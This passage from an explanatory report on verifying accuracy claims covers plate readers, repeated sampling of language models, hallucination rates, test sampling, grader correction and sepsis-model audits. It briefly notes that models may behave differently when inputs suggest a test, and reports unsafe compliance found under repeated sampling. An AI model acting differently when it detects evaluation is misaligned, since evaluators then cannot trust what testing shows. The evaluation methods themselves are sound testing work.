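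The choice of 498 as the denominator is also doubtful. The alerts concerned 5,911 different plates. For 4,575 of them, the record shows that officers took no action, but the software also records this if an officer selects nothing. Nobody knows how many of those cars were really stolen. Dividing 161 by all 5,911 plates would give 2.7%, which is no better as an error rate because it treats every unchecked alert as correct. The inspector general says the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that police had pulled over 161 people, but the audit counts alerts and doesn't include how many led to a stop.

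Whether a plate reader "worked" depends on where the claim draws the edge of the system:

| What the claim covers | Roseville, 2023 and 2024 | Los Angeles, August and September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The camera read the plate correctly | Wrong in 1,011 of 1,427 alerts | Right in the 161 disputed alerts |
| The car was really wanted | Unknown for the 416 correct matches | Wrong in the 161 disputed alerts |
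| Police stopped the right driver | No stops or arrests because of misreads | Number of wrongful stops unknown |

Roseville had no wrongful stops from its 1,011 misreads because its rules require dispatchers and officers to check the plate before acting. The camera's software alone produced mostly false alerts. If a claim doesn't specify whether the system includes these human checks, the vendor can take credit for the work of dispatchers and officers.

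Vendors can fairly object that they don't keep the hot lists. The Los Angeles police likewise responded to the audit by saying that the errors generally came from record updates outside their control, 404 Media reported. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, blames the FBI's national database, which he says gives other agencies no way to report that an entry is out of date. Flock lets local police suppress alerts for a plate they know has been cleared. The Institute for Justice collected at least 27 cases since 2018 in which police wrongly stopped, detained or arrested people after using fixed plate readers. It attributes only about a third of the mistakes to machine error, and the rest to officers who entered wrong information or misread the results. The cases come from news reports and court records, so they illustrate the kinds of error better than their frequency.

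Drivers suffer the consequences of a false alert whether the camera misread the plate or the record was out of date. A plate-reader vendor could therefore publish two figures. The first would be the share of passing plates that a named camera reads completely correctly, with misses and misreads listed separately. The vendor can measure this without outside help. The second would be the share of alerts that pointed to a wanted car, for a named police force over a named period, with false alerts divided into misreads and stale records. The vendor would need the police force's help to measure this, and both could use the breakdown to see what they each need to fix.

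### Language models that answer differently each time

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Plate readers mostly don't have this problem. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the model uses.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent each prompt in a set 100 times at each temperature and counted unsafe responses, such as the model complying with a request it should have refused. About 5.5% of responses failed at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. Safety tests often try each prompt only once or a few times. If a model fails on a prompt 5.5% of the time, a tester who tries that prompt three times will miss the failure 84% of the time.

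Three measures deal with repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of answering a certain question correctly, and each attempt is independent. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = p \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@1 is accuracy on a single try. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the probability that all k are right. For a model with a 90% chance on each try, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%. Pass@k makes sense when there is a reliable way to pick out the right answer, such as running each attempt at a piece of code through a set of tests. A customer who relies on every answer without checking needs pass^k. A vendor that says its model "solves 99.99% of tasks" without naming the measure could mean either.

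Testers don't know $p$, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ attempts right, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$. Take a model that gets five of six attempts right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of those ways avoid the wrong answer. Pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 33%, while pass@1 is 83% and pass@4 is 100%.

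### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses these measures to report how often leading models make mistakes on simple tasks. Google DeepMind released the test on November 24, 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

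The researchers ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models. For each family they then estimated the probability that a model would get all 16 attempts right, meaning four attempts at each of the four prompts. These are the results for the top five models, alongside what independent errors would produce:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 attempts | All 16, if errors were independent |
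|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |

The last column is the single-try figure raised to the 16th power. A model that is right 98% of the time would get all 16 attempts right only 72% of the time if its errors are independent, since $0.98^{16} \approx 0.72$. Small differences in single-try accuracy can therefore grow large over 16 attempts.

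The models did much better than that because their errors weren't spread at random. GPT-6.2 Astra tended to get a prompt right every time or wrong every time. Its failures amount to about 12 of the 544 prompts, which can spoil 12 families at most. The same number of wrong answers scattered over all the prompts would have spoiled many more. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

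A buyer should be able to remove many of the occasional errors by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, but this can't help with questions the model always gets wrong. Pass@1 alone counts both kinds of failure together. If the vendor also reports pass^k, the buyer can see which kind is more common.

The researchers chose prompts that models had failed, so none of these percentages is an everyday error rate. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the researchers did not choose the prompts to trip up those models. But models tend to share weaknesses, and 15 of the 18 failed on the same variant in one case.

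Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, concludes that the best model still makes mistakes on roughly one in thirteen easy questions over repeated tries. This misreads the result in two ways. The one in thirteen refers to question families, and a model fails a family if it makes a single mistake in 16 attempts. On single attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra failed about one time in 45. The questions were also chosen because they are hard for models, so the failure rate on ordinary simple questions is probably lower.

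The test was a fair way to compare models, and it also shows how much a complete claim has to specify. Some scores depended heavily on settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on all 16 attempts at low reasoning effort, which gives the model less time to work before answering, and 67.6% at its highest setting. The researchers counted refusals as failures. If they had counted refusals and other non-answers as correct, Claude Opus 5.5's score would have risen from 63.0% to 67.4%. Results also varied by task. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following but only 69.9% on tasks that depended on looking at a picture.

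Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged only 3% of them to be possibly correct or defensible. That is reassuring, but a vendor using an AI grader for its own product should also have people check a sample, including some of the answers the grader accepted.

A vendor that wants an accuracy figure for everyday use should draw its test cases from everyday work. For example, the seller of a tool that checks building-permit applications could pick past applications at random, run each one through the tool several times, and report both measures. A city could use the result to estimate how often to expect a wrong answer, though the result wouldn't apply to unrelated tasks.

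### Defining a hallucination rate

Vendors of language models also quote hallucination rates. Broadwater defines hallucination as "generating fabricated or ungrounded information presented as factual". Fabricated information is made up, while ungrounded information lacks support in the source the model was supposed to use. If a model summarises a contract and adds one party's correct address, which the contract doesn't contain, the address is true but ungrounded. A vendor has to say whether that counts as a hallucination and, for legal research tools, whether it counts when the tool cites a real case for something the judge never said.

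Then there is the question of what to divide by. Suppose a tool receives 200 questions, declines 50 and answers 150. Its answers contain 1,500 factual statements, of which 20 are fabricated, and those 20 appear in 15 different answers. The example is invented, and it supports three hallucination rates:

| Hallucination rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per statement | 20 of 1,500 | 1.3% |
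| Per question asked | 15 of 200 | 7.5% |
| Per answer given | 15 of 150 | 10% |

The per-statement rate is useful for comparing how accurately two models write, but it falls if a model pads its answers with safe, obvious facts. The per-answer rate is more useful to most customers, who want to know whether they can rely on a given answer. It needs to be reported alongside how often the tool declines to answer, because a tool that answered only the easiest questions could have a rate near zero.

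The choice of questions can change the result just as much. A model may do well on questions with well-known answers but invent an answer when asked about a case, study or product that doesn't exist. A test would miss this failure if it had no such questions and exaggerate it if it had no others. The vendor should also say whether the model could search the web or a database during the test, since customers may use it without that help.

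Put together, a checkable claim for an invented legal research tool might read:

> In March 2026 we drew 1,000 questions at random from those our customers had asked that month, and gave them to version 4 with its case database switched on. It answered 870 and declined 130. Of the 870 answers, 52 (6%; 95% confidence interval 4.6% to 7.8%) contained at least one statement that was false or that the cited source did not support. Two lawyers who do not work for us checked every statement against the sources, and a third settled their disagreements.

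A customer can use that figure to decide how far to rely on the tool. If errors are independent, a lawyer who gets ten answers from the tool has a 46% chance of receiving at least one with an unsupported or false statement, so it would be unwise to file any of them without checking the sources.

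## Drawing the test sample and calculating the result

To check a claim with stated conditions, a tester defines the population, draws and labels the cases, sets the pass rule, runs the system and calculates the result, in that order. A tester who picks the pass rule after seeing the result can make almost any system pass.

### Choosing and labelling the cases

The population is every case that the result is supposed to describe. For the hypothetical essay detector, it might be all essays of 500 to 3,000 words that undergraduates hand in at one university this year. The tester lists these essays and picks some at random. If lecturers volunteer essays instead, they may send the ones that struck them as odd, and no later calculation can correct for that.

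Random sampling is a slow way to find rare cases. If AI wrote 5% of the essays, a tester would need about 6,000 to get 300 AI-written ones, and couldn't be sure which they were. Using two separate samples is easier, one of essays that students certainly wrote and one of AI-written essays made for the test. The first gives the false positive rate and the second gives the sensitivity. The university can then calculate precision from those two rates and the prevalence of AI-written essays among its own students' work.

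The test cases must not be ones the vendor used to build the product. New cases are safest, and a tester who wants to reuse them has to keep them private. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 prompts and held back the other 432. In July 2026 NIST announced AITE, a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers and other experts can contribute a dataset and have NIST run leading models on it. A city could use the programme to learn which model handles permit applications best, but it would still have to test the finished tool.

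The people who decide the right answers should not know what the system answered. A radiologist who knows that the software found a tumour will look harder for one. Two people should label each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements, because one person makes too many mistakes even on easy material. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of their original questions, which were meant to be simple. On the questions that made it into the final test, 90.8% of the individual answers were right, and the researchers attributed every wrong answer to the person rather than the question.

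Reference answers also need checking, because a tester whose labels are wrong 1% of the time will probably be unable to confirm an error rate of 0.5%. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 question families after an audit found problems such as ambiguous pictures, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task.

### What a sample can support

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2 of 400 student essays. The best estimate of its false positive rate is 0.5%, but very different true rates could have produced the same result by chance. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range for the true rate. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which two or fewer errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which two or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Here the interval runs from 0.06% to 1.8%.

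The usual textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors would give −0.2% to 1.2%, but an error rate can't be negative, and the upper limit is too low. If the test finds no errors, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the test has proved the system perfect.

The exact method is simple when there are no errors. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

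$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a tester who finds no errors in n essays can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n. Finding no errors in 100 essays therefore supports "at most 3%". To support "at most 1%", the tester needs 299 essays without an error, and to support "at most 1 in 10,000", about 30,000.

These numbers are for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the error rate is too high and puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on that side. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit would drop below 1% only after 368 clean essays. Auditors should state which kind they used.

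A department could label 299 essays, but labeling 30,000 would be impractical. Most outsiders therefore cannot test claims about very rare errors. To confirm that at most nine in a million of Flock's alerts are wrong, a tester would have to check about 333,000 alerts and find every one correct.

### Fixing the pass rule

Demanding a clean run is hard on good systems. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.5%, half of what the claim permits, would get through 299 essays without an error only 22% of the time. A rule that allows some errors treats it more fairly but takes more essays:

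| Errors allowed | Essays needed to support "at most 1%" | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | Over 99% |

Under each of these rules, a detector whose true rate is exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. Factory inspectors call this the consumer's risk, and they call the chance of failing a good product the producer's risk. With a fixed number of essays, lowering one risk raises the other. To keep the consumer's risk at 5% and have the 0.5% detector pass nine times in ten, a tester needs about 2,550 essays and can allow up to 17 errors.

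The rule also has to settle who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the vendor states a false positive rate of 1% and the tester runs 1,000 student essays:

| Wrongly flagged essays | What the result supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The true rate is below 1% |
| 5 to 15 | Neither conclusion |
| 16 or more | The true rate is above 1% |

A university deciding whether to buy might reasonably treat the middle band as a fail, while a regulator accusing the vendor of false advertising would have to treat it as not proven. Both readings are correct, so the tester should write down beforehand which standard applies.

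A test is much less reliable if its rules are made after the results are seen. If a tester finds an error, decides that the batch was unusual and draws another 299 essays, a detector with a 1% error rate gets another chance to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% with one batch to 14% with up to three. Deciding late to exclude refusals or unreadable files has a similar effect.

The remedy is preregistration, which *Best Practice* (2026) recommends to third-party evaluators. It describes preregistration as reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before setting up the model. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

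The network also advises testers to split their cases, using two to five to explore, 70% to 80% to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. This split makes sense for finding out the most a model can do, but it is less suited to checking a stated figure, because the vendor has already stated the settings and there is little to adjust. A tester with 1,000 essays who saved only 200 for the final run could support no claim stronger than "at most 1.5%", even with no errors. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of cases usually matters more.

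A small trial run at the start of the test can catch faults in the set-up. The tester should keep every input and output, and record the model's version, settings and hosting company, because the International Network warns that the same model can perform differently on different hosts. It also warns that models may behave differently when the input suggests a test, so test cases should look like ordinary work.

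Its advice to disable internet access where possible, so that a model can't look up the answers, doesn't suit products that customers use with web search switched on. A test without search doesn't measure the product those customers use, so unpublished questions are the better protection.

### Cases the system didn't flag

Measuring sensitivity is harder when nobody knows in advance which cases are actually positive. Suppose a system screens 100,000 insurance claims for fraud and flags 1,000. Investigators check all 1,000 and find that 800 are fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Sensitivity also depends on how many of the other 99,000 claims are fraudulent, which investigators can't learn from the flagged ones. Roseville's review of plate-reader alerts likewise couldn't show how many wanted cars the cameras had missed.

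The tester has to sample the unflagged claims. If investigators check 1,000 of them at random and find three frauds, then

$$\text{missed frauds} \approx \frac{3}{1{,}000} \times 99{,}000 = 297 \qquad \text{sensitivity} \approx \frac{800}{800 + 297} = 73\%$$

This estimate rests on only three claims. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 1,000 runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, or from 61 to about 865 missed frauds. Sensitivity could therefore be as high as 93% or as low as 48%. The result would be consistent with both a vendor's advertised 90% and a critic's alleged 50%.

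Each fraud in the sample represents 99 in the whole set, so a single labelling mistake can change the estimate a lot. If one of the three claims turned out to be honest, the estimate would rise to 80%.

A larger sample would narrow the interval. Finding 30 frauds in 10,000 unflagged claims would give the same 73% with an interval of 65% to 80%, but investigators would have to examine ten times as many claims.

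Testers who can see the system's scores might look first among claims just below the threshold, where missed frauds are likely to be most common. This finds them efficiently but doesn't rule out fraud elsewhere. Say 4,000 claims fall in that band, and investigators check 500 of them and 500 of the other 95,000. Even if the second 500 contain no fraud, by the rule of three the fraud rate among the 95,000 could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 570 missed frauds. Sensitivity could then be under 60%.

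### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Checking thousands of open-ended answers by hand is expensive, so testers increasingly use another language model to grade them. The grader also makes mistakes, but testers can correct for these if people have measured how often they occur.

Suppose a grader passes 90% of a product's answers. On a calibration set, meaning a sample that people have also marked, it accepted 98% of the right answers and rejected 70% of the wrong ones. The answers it passes are then a mixture of right answers that it accepted and wrong answers that it let through. If $\theta$ is the product's true accuracy, $p$ the share of answers passed, $a$ the share of right answers accepted and $r$ the share of wrong answers rejected, then

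$$p = a\theta + (1-r)(1-\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{p + r - 1}{a + r - 1} = \frac{0.90 + 0.70 - 1}{0.98 + 0.70 - 1} = 88\%$$

Of every 1,000 answers, about 882 are right, and the grader accepts 865 of them. It also accepts 35 of the 118 wrong ones, for a total of 900 accepted. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such errors in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

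The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. If the tester measured the grader on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the product on 1,000, the corrected figure has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way, while the raw 90% appears to have a margin of only two. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the estimate that the grader accepts 98% of right answers. If the grader accepted only 95%, the true accuracy would be 92%, higher than the raw figure. In this example, about seven in ten of the human checks should therefore go to right answers.

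A weak grader makes the correction unstable because the formula divides by $a + r - 1$. This divisor is 0.68 here and would be zero for a grader that passes right and wrong answers equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance grows with the inverse square of this divisor, so the margin would be more than three times as wide at 0.2 as at 0.68.

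Small calibration sets can also make a test inconclusive. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction shrank the difference between two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. With only 48 calibration cases per condition, the interval included zero.

Sometimes the correction fails completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that checked conversations in which AI agents handled transactions for customers. In one batch it reported no defects, but people then confirmed 23. When the reported defect rate is zero, the formula returns zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. As with unflagged claims, only a human check of the conversations the grader passed can help.

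The correction also assumes that the grader is equally reliable on the calibration set and on the product under test. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) works out when that assumption fails. A grader may be worse at spotting mistakes in long answers than in short ones. If the tester calibrates it on a model that gives short answers and then uses it to grade one that gives long answers, it might reject only 40% of the wrong answers instead of 70%. The same 90% pass rate would then mean a true accuracy of 79%, but the tester would still report 88%.

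Taking a majority vote over several runs of the grader doesn't reliably correct its errors. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* shows that voting makes the grader more accurate on answers it usually judges correctly and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. If the grader is right 40% of the time on some type of answer, the majority of three votes is right only 35% of the time.

Testers don't always have the calibration data they need. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. Some pairs in the larger set compared two human reviewers, but none of the 164 did, and the researchers call the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested". It is safer to check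 a stated figure by having people mark a random sample of the product's own answers.

### Results for separate groups

A random sample often has too few members of a small group to show how well the system works for them. If 5% of a university's students write in a second language, a random sample of 1,000 student essays will include about 50 of theirs. Even if the detector flags none of the 50, the result supports only the claim that it wrongly flags at most 6% of that group's essays. Supporting a claim of at most 1% for each group requires 299 clean essays from that group, with none flagged.

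The tester can deliberately include more essays from small groups, as long as the overall figure then gives each group its real weight. The detector in the earlier model claim wrongly flagged 3% of second-language students' essays and 0.5% of the others. At a university where second-language students write 5% of the essays, its overall rate would be lower than the stated 1%:

$$0.05 \times 3\% + 0.95 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.6\%$$

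A strict pass rule is much harder to meet when a system has to pass for every group. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% in each of ten groups, a tenth of what the claim permits. If passing requires no errors on 299 essays from each group, the detector will pass all ten only 5% of the time. Allowing five errors in 1,049 essays per group raises that to about 99%, but the test then needs more than 10,000 essays in total. A tester who can't collect that many should choose the groups at greatest risk beforehand and publish wide intervals for the others.

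### Related questions and NIST's guidance

Test cases are often related, but the calculations so far have treated each one as separate evidence. If a tester asks ten questions about each of 100 contracts, a model that misreads one contract may get several of the questions about it wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that several questions about one passage carry less information than the same number about different passages, so a standard calculation makes the result look too certain.

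The loss can be large. With $n$ questions in groups of $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between results in the same group, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the 1,000 contract questions are worth 270. At 90% accuracy the margin grows from 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points. Asking two questions about each of 500 contracts would be worth about 770.

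A tester who doesn't know $\rho$ can use a clustered bootstrap. A computer draws 100 contracts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the accuracy on all their questions. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Kelly and colleagues resampled whole families of prompts this way. Anyone calculating an interval for Roseville's misreads should resample vehicles instead of alerts, because one car set off several false alerts.

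Repeated runs of one prompt raise a similar problem, because they give a much more precise estimate of the failure rate on that prompt than on new ones. Broadwater describes the differences between temperature settings as statistically stable because of the large number of samples, but those samples were repeated attempts at the same prompts.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) names two quantities a tester might measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all questions similar to those. A buyer nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, because customers won't ask the test questions.

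The interval depends on whether the audit estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, explains that the usual method averages the scores over all questions and calculates the standard error from how much they vary. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Among the 22 language models in the study, some pairs may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set of similar questions. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its model beat a rival's on a test even if the evidence doesn't show that it would do better on new questions.

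Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the capability of each AI model. It usually gives narrower intervals than the simple average and can expose faulty questions, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. The simple average has an advantage in an audit that a vendor may dispute, because the vendor has fewer assumptions to challenge.

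NIST has two other documents in draft. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST opened it for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which lists third-party evaluators among its readers. The other draft covers uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, and is open for comment until February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST's evaluation guidelines are voluntary, so vendors have to follow them only if a contract or law requires it.

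### Conformal prediction

Some vendors can offer a system that gives a list of possible answers, and state how often the list contains the right one, instead of offering a single answer and an overall error rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, is a way of making such lists with a mathematical guarantee.

Suppose a tool sorts building-permit applications into 20 categories and gives each category a score. The city wants lists that contain the right category at least 90% of the time:

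1. It takes 999 past applications whose right category it knows, none of which the vendor used to build the tool.
2. For each one, it records how badly the tool did, as one minus the score for the right category.
3. It sorts the 999 results from best to worst and takes the 900th as a cut-off.
4. For each new application, it lists every category for which one minus the score is no higher than the cut-off.

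If the new application comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its result is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the best 900, in which case the list contains the right category. The guarantee holds however good or bad the tool is, and nobody needs to know how the tool computes its scores.

A bad tool can score well by producing long lists. If it always listed all 20 categories, its list would include the correct one 100% of the time but would be useless, so the vendor should also state the average list length.

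The 90% is an average over all applications. If nine in ten are for houses and the rest are for factories, the lists could still meet the guarantee if they contained the right category for 95% of houses and only 45% of factories. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 applications in the calibration set, the true rate for any one set will usually lie between 88% and 92%.

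The guarantee no longer holds when new applications stop resembling the old ones. If the city redesigns its form, or starts receiving applications for a kind of building that hardly existed before, a new application no longer has an equal chance of landing anywhere in the order. The rate could then fall to any level, and the city couldn't reliably detect the drop from the lists alone. Statisticians can adjust the cut-off for some kinds of distribution shift, but they need to know how the mix of applications has changed and must assume that the right category for a given application has stayed the same.

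Exact binomial intervals depend on the same condition. An interval of 0.7% to 1.4% applies to essays like those in the test, and it may not hold for next year's essays if students change how they write. Adding more test cases from the old population wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate for that population more precise.

The city can check for a shift by having staff label 100 new applications each month. If the lists contain the right category 90% of the time, there is only about a 2% chance that 17 or more of that month's 100 lists will lack it. A month with 17 or more misses is therefore a good reason to recalibrate the tool on recent applications, and to stop relying on the 90% figure until that is done.

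## What independent tests of vendors' figures have found

Outside researchers have tested vendors' accuracy figures for a sepsis alarm, detectors of AI-written text and legal research tools. NIST tests face recognition software year-round. These tests sharply contradicted some figures and supported others. When a vendor and a tester disagreed, they had usually measured different things.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

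Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of American hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. In its documentation for version 1, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

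In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, sensitivity was 33% and precision 12%.

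Singh traced the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and dropped scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

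Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do first. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but can't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have caught fewer than 33% of the sepsis cases.

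Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers considered this a poor result because those patients made up only 7% of the patients with sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all stays, so staff would have had to review about 38 flagged stays to find each of these patients.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test, on 77,000 adults, of how much the timing of the predictions matters. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before the first order for a blood culture. The software was therefore little better than guessing when a warning would have been most useful.

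Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023 for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). Version 1 of the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. Counting alerts at any time during the visit raised this to about 41%, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let hospitals retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, which supports Epic's figure (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Version 1 scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four health systems.

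Despite a good AUC, the model gave clinicians many false alarms because only a few percent of patients had sepsis. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave advance warning of about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

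Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored version 2 in two ways on 31,951 stays at hospitals near Boston:

- **Per patient.** They took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. The AUC was 0.86 and precision was 14.5%.
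- **Per prediction.** Every hour, they took the highest recent score and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC was 0.62 and precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often mute the alarm for a while after each alert. In a simulation with eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

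The gap may be smaller elsewhere. Wong's team also scored individual predictions, using a 12-hour window, and got an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85. The Boston hospitals used the version that Epic hadn't adapted to local patients, but this can't be the whole explanation, because that version did well when scored per patient. A hospital can use the per-patient figure to decide which patients to put on a watch list, but a nurse who has to answer every alert needs the per-prediction figure.

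### Detectors of AI-written text

The economist Brian Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review (*Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*) that he found claims of 99% success on AI detectors' websites, which nobody could check without running a test. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Emi (2025) claims that the company Pangram has "the lowest false positive rate in the industry".

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested AI-text detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including novels, news, résumés and reviews, and on matching passages written by four language models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. A free open-source detector flagged 95%. Pangram missed between 1% and 3% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them.

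Three later tests also ran detectors on human writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 texts from a published benchmark. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established authors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used 20,100 web pages from a control period, which its researchers treated as human-written. The last column uses the previous section's method for small numbers of errors.

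| Test | Human texts | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged | Originality.ai flagged | Pangram's true rate is at most (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0 | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 2 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.03% |

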